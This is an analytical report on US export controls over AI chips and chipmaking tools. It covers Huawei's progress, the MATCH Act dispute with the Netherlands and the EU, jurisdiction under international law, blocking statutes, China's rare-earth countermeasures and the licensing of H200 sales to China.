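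China also still buys many American machines. Lam Research earned $2.89 billion there in the quarter to 27 September 2026, or 35 per cent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). The share was 43 per cent a year earlier, and Lam says licence rules have cut its sales. Some of these machines go to foreign-owned plants in China and many make older chips, but a country with an independent supply chain would not need to spend this much.

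For the 2030s, Huawei plans to stack processor dies to fit in more transistors without better lithography. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines needed for this, and Epoch thinks that may be one reason Huawei chose the method. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030.

American-based suppliers still dominate the most advanced chip design software. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed Chinese design tools for 14-nanometre and older chips, but its Ascend chips use more advanced processes. Customers also face a software problem, because most AI code relies on Nvidia's CUDA platform. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

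### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Chinese chips have taken over much of their home market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share in China fell to zero, and analysts expect domestic suppliers to reach 90 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and Beijing's push for self-reliance. Because the market is short of chips, domestic suppliers can hold a large share of it even with the low output that Epoch estimates.

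Critics of the controls say that Washington created this market for Huawei. Their best evidence is that Chinese AI companies still buy Nvidia chips when they can, which suggests that many would never have put up with Huawei's software if they had a choice. Once they have to use it, they find its faults and help fix them. Epoch thinks the controls have greatly slowed Huawei down, but accepts that they push work onto Huawei's Ascend chips and could improve the software this way. Huawei's phone business similarly turned to SMIC for its best processors after it lost TSMC.

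The opposing argument is that Beijing had decided on self-sufficiency long before the US controls. It set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and in 2015 it set a target for China to make 70 per cent of the chips it needed by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States put it on the Entity List and four years before the controls on AI chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, even where foreign machines were still available. This suggests that the government wanted to do more than replace what China had lost.

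However, Beijing's spending also grew as the controls tightened. The chip fund's third round raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, well over twice as much as the first. No one can say how much of that China would have spent anyway.

Memory chips allow a rough comparison. Foreign companies can still sell ordinary memory in China, yet state support and high prices during a worldwide shortage were enough to give Chinese memory makers a record year in 2026. The United States cut off HBM in December 2024, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to replace it, but two years later none was making it in volume. The comparison is imperfect because HBM is harder to make and the controls also restrict the machines for making it. Still, it suggests that the controls have so far done more to win Huawei customers than to help it make chips for them.

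## Do allied and host governments accept the rules?

A company may obey an American export rule that its government hasn't agreed to. ASML needs light sources from California, so it would probably comply whatever the Dutch government thought. A government that agrees usually writes a similar control into its own law, and then its customs officers, licensing staff and prosecutors help enforce it. Without that help, BIS has to rely mainly on companies' fear of losing American supplies.

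In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to part of what Washington wanted. By December 2026, the Dutch government was lobbying Congress against a bill that would require much more. The countries that host data centres had less say in the rules that apply to them.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

When the United States restricted chipmaking tools for China in October 2022, American toolmakers lost sales that Dutch and Japanese companies could still make. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan then began controlling exports of 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023. Its rule doesn't name China, but it makes sales to China harder than sales to 42 friendlier countries and territories.

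The Dutch rule followed on 1 September 2023 and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines. These print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. They are a generation older than the extreme-ultraviolet machines, which ASML has never shipped to China. The Dutch government added two older immersion models in September 2024.

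Both governments were controlling exports from their own territory, so nobody could object that they were regulating foreigners abroad. But their controls mostly listed particular machines, which made them narrower than the American rules, which also restrict what companies may send to an advanced Chinese chip plant and what help Americans may give it.

The exemption from BIS's December 2024 equipment rules let both governments keep making decisions about their own companies. It did not cover machines shipped from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel, even though American, Japanese and European toolmakers have factories in some of those countries.

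### Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

South Korea and Taiwan depend on American permission in another way, because their companies own chip plants in China. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing. All of these plants use American machines and need spare parts for them.

The October 2022 controls could have stopped those supplies. BIS first gave the companies one-year authorisations and later open-ended ones under Validated End-User, a programme for approved foreign plants. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the Korean companies' status at the end of the year, and it withdrew TSMC's too. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. Just before the deadline it approved annual licences for 2026.

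An annual licence gives BIS far more influence than an open-ended one. A memory plant costs billions of dollars and runs for decades, but its owner now needs permission every year to keep buying parts. The South Korean government could negotiate the terms but could not issue the licence.

Taiwan also has its own controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted foreign organisations, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to send them controlled goods. That requirement would remain even if the United States dropped its Huawei rule.

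### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026. Its purpose is to make allied controls on chipmaking equipment as strict as American ones. The House text of U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets a timetable:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American agencies list the equipment and the chip plants it covers.
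2. Meanwhile, they negotiate with every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes such equipment or its components and isn't a country of concern, such as China or Russia.
3. By day 150, they either certify to Congress that all of these countries have adopted matching controls or name the ones that have not.
4. For equipment from the countries they name, they must issue regulations that put it under US jurisdiction and restrict its sale and servicing.

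The agencies could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension. The act would expire after five years.

Under the 2023 lithography rule, an ally need only add the machine to its own control list, but the MATCH Act would also require it to refuse licences as a matter of policy. If the American agencies found that an ally had aligned its controls and later weakened them substantially, they would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days. American officials would therefore be judging how the Dutch government applied Dutch law.

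The bill covers all DUV immersion machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is the alignment precision that the 2023 rule uses to separate restricted machines from permitted ones. That rule also applies only when the buyer will make advanced chips. The bill drops this condition, so a Chinese company could not buy even an old immersion machine to make chips for cars.

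Servicing means almost any help with a machine, in person or remotely, including repairs, software updates, training and advice. Under the House text, companies would need a licence to service equipment at the covered plants, and the agencies would refuse it. Negotiators later softened this. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

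The House text exempts existing plants in China as long as companies from outside the countries of concern own and run them, which would protect Samsung's plant in Xi'an and TSMC's in Nanjing. But another part of the definition, which does not repeat the exemption, covers plants owned by any company that has a joint development or collaboration agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing a Chinese toolmaker's etching machines. If their arrangement with that toolmaker counted as such an agreement, their plants might lose the exemption.

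The bill would also let BIS avoid much of the argument about extraterritorial law. BIS could restrict what ASML does with "essential components" already subject to US law, without claiming jurisdiction over the Dutch machine itself. For example, it could let ASML's Californian subsidiary send light sources to the Netherlands only for machines that will not go to China. The United States would then be controlling an export from its own territory, though the effect on ASML would be much the same.

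### How Europe answered

The Dutch foreign ministry objected mainly to the reach of the US MATCH Act, calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 18 November 2026). The Dutch government prefers to decide on licences case by case (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the government was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to block the bill. If the bill passed, the government would formally ask Washington not to enforce it. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

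Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media report that relays *Politico*. Germany has its own industry to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

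In Paris two days later, Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said Europe had to show solidarity when a member country came under economic pressure, but did not name the United States (Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*). The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that the EU was also considering how to retaliate. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since 2023, lets it respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to its market.

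The Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose Chinese business. But open resistance would be riskier for Japan than for the Netherlands, because Japan relies heavily on the United States for its defence and has no equivalent of the EU to bargain alongside it.

The bill could cost ASML a lot, though estimates vary. China provided 33 per cent of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, which would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion based on 2025 revenue. But IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China, so Dassen's figure must include more than service fees, perhaps sales of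 new machines to customers who would not buy them without maintenance.

### Do unequal controls leave a gap?

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that American controls achieve less when China can buy comparable machines from allies. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the aim is controls that "apply uniformly to U.S. and allied countries". FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, says in its endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), that the bill closes an "allied gap".

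Šefčovič says that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". He and the sponsors can both be right, because leakage means controlled goods reaching forbidden buyers, while the sponsors object to sales that Dutch law allows. Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s report on ASML. This gap in the controls matters for AI because Huawei's Ascend processors depend on such equipment.

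It is less clear that the bill would close the gap without doing too much harm. The IO+ article on the Dutch rejection reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them at first. A servicing ban would work faster, because yields at Chinese plants would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. But negotiators have softened that part of the bill, and critics warn that Chinese engineers would learn to repair and copy the machines.

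John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will eventually push ASML out of the market anyway. If he is right, the Dutch are protecting revenue they will lose in time. Even so, ASML has good reason to prefer several more years of sales, particularly if it spends part of the proceeds on developing its next machines.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act 36 to 8 in April. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal's report on the package describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and require exporters to track where chips go.

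A few days later, it was still uncertain whether the package would include the MATCH Act. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the act. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress for further limits on China, so a delay would give the Dutch more time to negotiate but wouldn't end the dispute.

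### The countries that host data centres

Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have less to bargain with than the Netherlands or Japan. Foreign toolmakers have factories in Singapore and Malaysia, but none of the five countries is home to a toolmaker as hard to replace as ASML or Tokyo Electron. All five want to buy chips, and under the November 2026 rule most of their companies need an American licence to do so.

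Singapore responded that it was studying the rule. In February 2025, a trade minister, Tan See Leng, had already told parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. But he also said that Singapore expected companies to take account of such controls where they applied to their business, and would not tolerate companies using their links with Singapore to evade them.

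Malaysia has gone further by using its own law. Since July 2025, anyone who wants to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia has had to notify the government at least 30 days in advance and get a permit. The Malaysian government can enforce this rule without asking an American court or accepting that US law applies in Johor. But the rule only covers chips that leave Malaysia, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips there.

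Malaysia had also learned how sensitive the choice of chips could be. In May 2025, a week after BIS warned companies about Huawei's Ascend processors, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use the chips. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day, and the government said a private company was behind the project. No court had ordered the withdrawal, but Malaysia was negotiating with Washington over tariffs at the time and needed Nvidia chips for its data centres.

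These governments had large planned investments to protect before the November rule. In 2024 Microsoft announced $2.2 billion for Malaysia, $1.7 billion for Indonesia and $2.7 billion for Brazil, and Amazon announced about $9 billion for Singapore. Amazon also planned to spend $5 billion in Thailand. Some of the largest plans came from the Chinese group ByteDance. Its subsidiary TikTok promised Thailand $8.8 billion over five years and announced a data centre project in north-eastern Brazil worth more than 200 billion reais (roughly $37 billion). Such totals usually cover many years and include buildings and power as well as chips.

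The exemption for American-headquartered buyers covers Microsoft and Amazon, but not a Malaysian company building a data centre beside theirs. A host government could reasonably see this as protection for American cloud companies. BIS would answer that a company with an American parent is easier to investigate and punish, which is true, but the rule still gives American companies a commercial advantage over local rivals.

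ByteDance already needed a licence to buy chips for its foreign data centres, and now faces the limit on renting them too. Paktechstan, the site that publishes Faisal, reported in late November that the American curbs had frozen billions of dollars in Asian data centre loans linked to ByteDance and Alibaba. A project can stall when a lender pulls out, even if the host government has not decided anything about the rule.

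Brazil could retaliate under its Economic Reciprocity Law of April 2025, which allows countermeasures against foreign trade measures that interfere with its sovereign choices. But restricting American goods or suspending American companies' intellectual property rights would not get a Brazilian data centre its accelerators. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion, so host governments have strong reasons to cooperate even if they dislike the rule.

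### Does international law allow it?

The Dutch complaint about sovereignty rests on the general principle that a state can regulate conduct only if it has a recognised connection to that conduct. Teter takes the main connections from a restatement of American foreign relations law, a reference work that summarises how the United States understands its international obligations. The table shows how they apply to two sales from Taiwan. In one, a Taiwanese company sells Huawei an ordinary chip for a household appliance. In the other, a Taiwanese company sells a Beijing data centre a leading AI chip.

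| Ground of jurisdiction | What a state may regulate | Household chip for Huawei | AI chip for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct inside its borders | No connection | No connection |
| Effects | Conduct abroad with direct, substantial and foreseeable effects at home | Very weak | Open to dispute |
| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies | No connection | None, unless an American company is the seller |
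| Protection | Foreign conduct directed against its security | Hard to defend | Strongest available ground |

The nationality ground covers more of the AI trade than the table suggests, because Nvidia is American and sells most of the chips. The United States can forbid Nvidia to supply a Beijing company without going beyond accepted principles of jurisdiction. US jurisdiction is harder to justify when a Malaysian owner resells a server or a Taiwanese foundry makes a chip for a Korean designer. BIS says its jurisdiction follows the item, but European governments rejected that idea in 1982, when they argued that goods and technology have no nationality.

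The protective ground is therefore the main basis for jurisdiction over many foreign sales. Its classic examples are spying, counterfeiting a state's currency and falsifying its official documents. These acts are aimed at the state, while a company that sells chips to China is usually trying to make money. BIS would answer that the buyer could use the chips to build better weapons, and that a state may act before anyone uses those weapons against it.

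Teter accepts this argument for the versions of the direct product rule that control specific dangerous items. She thinks international law would probably defer to the United States on those versions. That would include the version for AI chips. She objects mainly to the Entity List versions, because they restrict consumer goods that most other Chinese buyers can get without a licence.

Trade treaties allow exceptions for national security, and international tribunals usually let states decide what their security requires. But in 2019, a World Trade Organization panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that a state must invoke the exception in good faith and can't relabel an economic interest as a security one.

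The United States suspended its rule on companies at least half owned by listed organisations in return for China lifting limits on rare earth exports. Teter argues that a government that believed the rule was necessary for its security would not have traded it away. The rule was also poorly targeted. It would cover a company if fifty listed firms each owned 1 per cent and a British investor owned the rest, but not a company in which one listed firm held 49 per cent.

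The poor drafting supports her case better than the bargain does. Rare earths go into missiles, aircraft and radar, so the United States may have given up one security measure to protect another. Governments also trade security measures in arms control talks, and doing so is not an admission that the measures were never about security.

### Does the American statute allow it?

Teter also argues that BIS may have exceeded the power Congress gave it. The Export Control Reform Act lets the President control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which she reads as covering only jurisdiction that already existed. Under the act, controls the United States imposes alone should also be limited to specific security and foreign policy interests, and officials are to consider the effect on American competitiveness.

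The *Charming Betsy* rule, from an 1804 Supreme Court case, supports her reading. Under this rule, American courts should read an ambiguous statute so that it doesn't conflict with international law. But if Congress clearly chooses to break international law, the courts follow the statute.

One problem for Teter's reading is that Congress could hardly have meant to exclude every foreign-made product when it passed the act in 2018, because a direct product rule had by then existed for almost sixty years. She has a better argument that Congress did not foresee a version covering nearly everything a listed company might buy, since BIS did not write one until 2020.

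The MATCH Act would order the agencies to "establish U.S. jurisdiction" over foreign chipmaking machines, so nobody could argue that Congress had left the matter unclear. The Dutch could still object under international law, but that objection would be much less useful in an American court. Companies challenging other BIS rules might also cite the Act as evidence that Congress extends jurisdiction explicitly when it wants to.

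### Why courts are unlikely to settle it

A government that thinks the United States has exceeded its jurisdiction has few places to sue. The International Court of Justice would need American consent to hear the case, because the United States withdrew from the court's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. A World Trade Organization panel can still rule on a complaint, but the losing side can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges, because the United States has blocked their appointment. The United States also maintains that international bodies should not second-guess a state's view of its own security.

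Foreign governments can't sue the United States in American courts without its consent. Companies can't use those courts to enforce World Trade Organization agreements, and to challenge an export rule they generally have to show that BIS plainly exceeded its powers. The federal appeals court in Washington has compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate last throw in American football. In 2022 the same court read the export statute broadly in a case brought by a Chinese textile company that was put on the Entity List over alleged human rights abuses, though the court was deciding only whether to suspend the listing during the case.

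A company has a better chance of challenging the rules in court if BIS penalizes it, because courts can review penalties. But a company big enough to afford the case usually wants to keep trading with the United States, so it prefers to settle. Seagate paid $300 million without contesting BIS's jurisdiction over hard drives made in Asia. Foreign courts are more willing to reject American claims of jurisdiction, as a Dutch court did in the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, but they can't protect a company from losing its American suppliers.

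### What blocking laws can do

A blocking law forbids companies to obey certain foreign rules. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. EU companies may not comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the European Commission authorises them to. They must tell the Commission if those laws affect their interests, and they can sue anyone who causes them losses by applying those laws. EU courts won't enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws.

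The annex doesn't include the American chip controls, so ASML remains free to follow them. If the MATCH Act passed, the Commission could add it to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected. ASML could then be breaking European law if it refused a Chinese order because of the Act. It could ask the Commission for an exemption by showing that disobeying the Act would seriously harm the company. That would not be difficult, because ASML depends on American parts.

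Britain has a more flexible law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. Ministers can use it against any foreign trade measure that threatens British commercial interests, without first adding the measure to a list. They can order companies to report foreign demands and forbid them to comply. Britain used this power in 1982, and it also kept a version of the EU statute after Brexit.

Blocking laws often fail because companies fear American penalties more than the penalties for breaking the blocking laws. In 2018 the French oil company Total and the Danish shipping group Maersk withdrew from Iran even though the EU had revived its blocking statute. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for violating the statute, less than 1 per cent of what Seagate paid BIS. A company cut off from American banks or components could lose its whole business.

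Under a blocking law, it is also hard to distinguish a business decision from obedience to a foreign government. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a case in which Telekom Deutschland had ended its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The court held that a company may generally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed American law, it has to prove that it had another motive. ASML could cite a shortage of machines, doubts about payment or the difficulty of servicing equipment in China as its motive.

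The EU statute had more success as a bargaining tool in the 1990s. The EU also brought a case against the American law on Cuba at the World Trade Organization, then suspended it while the two sides negotiated. The law was not repealed, but until 2019 American presidents suspended its most disputed part every six months. That part let Americans sue foreign companies over confiscated property. The Dutch government is seeking a similar arrangement by planning to ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act. The House text would make this harder than it was with Cuba, because it allows only one delay of up to 90 days.

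## How has China answered, and what has been traded away?

European governments have mostly responded to American export rules by protesting and threatening blocking laws. China has blocking laws too, but in October 2025 it also wrote similar export rules of its own, relying on its control of rare earths instead of chip technology. A month later, China and the United States suspended their newest rules as part of a trade truce.

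Rare earths are 17 metals, many with unusual magnetic or optical properties. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep strong magnets working at high temperatures. Chipmaking machines need strong magnets in the motors that position wafers.

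### A Chinese version of the American rules

On 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required foreign companies to get the ministry's permission before exporting certain rare-earth products to any country except China. The notice covers:

- listed products made abroad in which certain Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1 per cent of the value
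- listed products made abroad with technology for mining, smelting or separating rare earths, making magnets or recycling
- listed products of Chinese origin that a foreign owner sends on to another country.

Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the first two clauses as China's versions of the *de minimis* and foreign direct product rules. In a Georgetown University translation, the technology clause covers only products that also use Chinese rare earths. The Chinese wording can also mean that only the technology has to be Chinese, which would be closer to the American rule.

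The list consists mainly of magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets (the blocks of metal from which chip plants deposit thin films). Finished chips aren't on it, so the notice would have affected AI compute mostly through the machines and materials that chip plants need.

Suppose a German company makes a $20,000 motor whose magnets contain $100 of Chinese dysprosium. The share is 0.5 per cent, so the company would need Beijing's permission to sell the motor to a Dutch toolmaker. If the toolmaker builds it into a $2 million machine with no other listed metals, the share falls to 0.005 per cent, which is below the threshold. A spare motor for the same machine would still need permission.

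The Chinese threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American one of 25 per cent, though BIS has no threshold for some chipmaking tools.

The ministry would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users, to companies on its control lists and to subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials for producing them, and on exports for research on AI with potential military uses. Chinese officials could therefore have held up a motor for TSMC's most advanced plant, much as US officials can hold up an accelerator for Shanghai.

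| | American rules | China's Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Content threshold | Usually 25%, zero for some products | 0.1% |
| Production test | Listed technology or software, or essential plant equipment derived from it | Rare-earth technology, with no clause on plant equipment |
| Products | AI chips, chipmaking tools and, for some buyers, anything | Listed metals, magnets, magnet parts and sputtering targets |
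| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered at 50% ownership, under suspension | Covered at 50% ownership, under suspension |
| Notice to the next buyer | Model certificate, mostly voluntary | Compulsory declaration |
| Status in early December 2026 | Mostly in force | Under suspension |

Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* calls the notice the first practical use of Article 49 of China's dual-use export regulations, which allows such controls on foreign-made goods. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*, China presented the notice as a response to circumvention by people who had supplied rare earths to military users.

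The content and technology clauses were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them before that date. So it is not yet known how the ministry would trace a few grams of dysprosium through a foreign supply chain, or what it would do to a German company that ignored the rules.

### Gallium, germanium and antimony

China had already used simpler controls on minerals. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and germanium, used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. In September 2024 it added antimony, used in ammunition and flame retardants.

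On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, China went further by banning some exports to the United States alone. It would in principle allow no exports of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials such as industrial diamonds, and would check graphite exports more strictly. It also threatened legal action against anyone in any country who passed such Chinese goods on to American buyers. This rule was already extraterritorial, though narrower than Notice 61 because it covered only goods from China.

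American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply in the months after the ban, which suggests that some Chinese antimony was still reaching the United States through third countries, a familiar way around export controls.

Licences gave Beijing more leverage than the ban did. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with Washington, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May. The requirements have stayed in force through all the later truces.

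### Laws against obeying foreign restrictions

China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021. If a foreign law stops a Chinese company from trading normally with a third country, the company must report this within 30 days, and the ministry can order Chinese companies not to comply with the law. The ministry issued no such order in the first four years of the rules. The rules apply more readily to sanctions on Iran than to chip controls, because a Dutch company's refusal to sell a machine to Shanghai doesn't involve China's trade with a third country.

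The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader. It forbids organisations and individuals to carry out or assist foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies. Victims can sue in Chinese courts, and the government can freeze the assets of those responsible or ban dealings with them.

In May 2025, after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone carrying out the American measure might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A European bank with a Shanghai branch could then risk a Chinese lawsuit if it refused to finance an Ascend cluster because of the BIS warning, or an American penalty for knowingly financing chips made in violation of US rules if it agreed.

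China also has an Unreliable Entity List, which it can use to bar foreign organisations from trade and investment in China. It added 14 names on the day of Notice 61, including TechInsights, the research company that had found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI processor.

China has been more careful with the suppliers it needs. ASML and TSMC refuse some Chinese orders because of export controls, but they still do a large business in China selling what the controls allow. If China punished them, its factories could lose the machines and chips they can still get.

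### The first trades over chips

The US and Chinese governments began trading relief from each other's export controls in the summer of 2025. In late May, BIS told the main suppliers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in early July, after Beijing agreed to speed up licences for rare-earth exports.

Washington next reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had effectively banned from China in April. In July, Nvidia said American officials had assured it that they would grant licences promptly, Wccftech reported. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the reversal as part of the agreement on magnets. Representative John Moolenaar objected that the H20 had helped companies like DeepSeek to rise. In August, President Trump announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

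Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, and officials pressed companies to explain why they needed the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, roughly 1 per cent of its H20 sales in the quarter when the ban began.

### The Affiliates Rule and the truce

Before September 2025, BIS generally treated a listed company's subsidiaries as separate businesses. A supplier could sell to an unlisted subsidiary unless it had reason to think the goods would go to the listed parent. On 30 September, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which applied the parent's restrictions to any company in which one or more listed organisations owned at least 50 per cent.

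The rule also covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia the same day, saying it feared that Wingtech would move essential production and know-how abroad. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers warned that they might have to halt production.

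Nine days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule, China issued Notice 61, which had its own 50 per cent clause. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software. He and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce when they met in South Korea on 30 October. In November, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls and its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

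A year later, neither side was ready to let the suspensions lapse or make them permanent. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, and China extended the suspension of its October controls to the same date. Both extensions came before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

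China also extended by two months its suspension of the April 2025 ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes the extension to the eighth round of trade talks. Exporters must still apply for a licence to supply these organisations.

China's suspension of part of its export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony runs until 27 January 2027 (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). China kept the 2024 order's ban on dual-use exports to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

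Washington has continued to add other controls during the truce. In November 2026 BIS issued its remote-access rule and announced the Megaspeed listings. China still announced its extension on gallium a day after the listings, apparently because it considered the truce worth keeping despite both measures or had already decided to extend it.

### A 25 per cent charge on the H200

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 per cent share. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and its memory is faster than either chip's.

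BIS put this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Covington (2026) lists the conditions. Among other things, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, the buyer has to screen remote users, and no military user may get access. For each chip model, the computing power an exporter sends to China and Macau under licence can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

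The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for reexports from other countries and transfers within China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that this presumption also still applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Alibaba's head office in Hangzhou might therefore get a licence that its Singapore subsidiary would normally be refused.

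Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before it can export them under the new policy. The government collects its money on that import, through a 25 per cent tariff that began on the same day. The tariff covers chips in two narrow performance ranges, which fit the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X. Pillsbury (2026) notes that it exempts nearly every domestic use, so in practice it falls on chips bound for China.

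The detour probably has a legal purpose too. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for processing export licence applications. A tariff on imports avoids both prohibitions, at least in form. But the arrangement depends on the foreign direct product rule, because without it Nvidia could ship the chips straight from Taiwan to Shanghai without paying the US Treasury.

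### How many chips were sold?

BIS approved far more chips than Nvidia delivered. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If they ran at H100 speed, the approved chips would roughly equal Huawei's estimated 2026 output.

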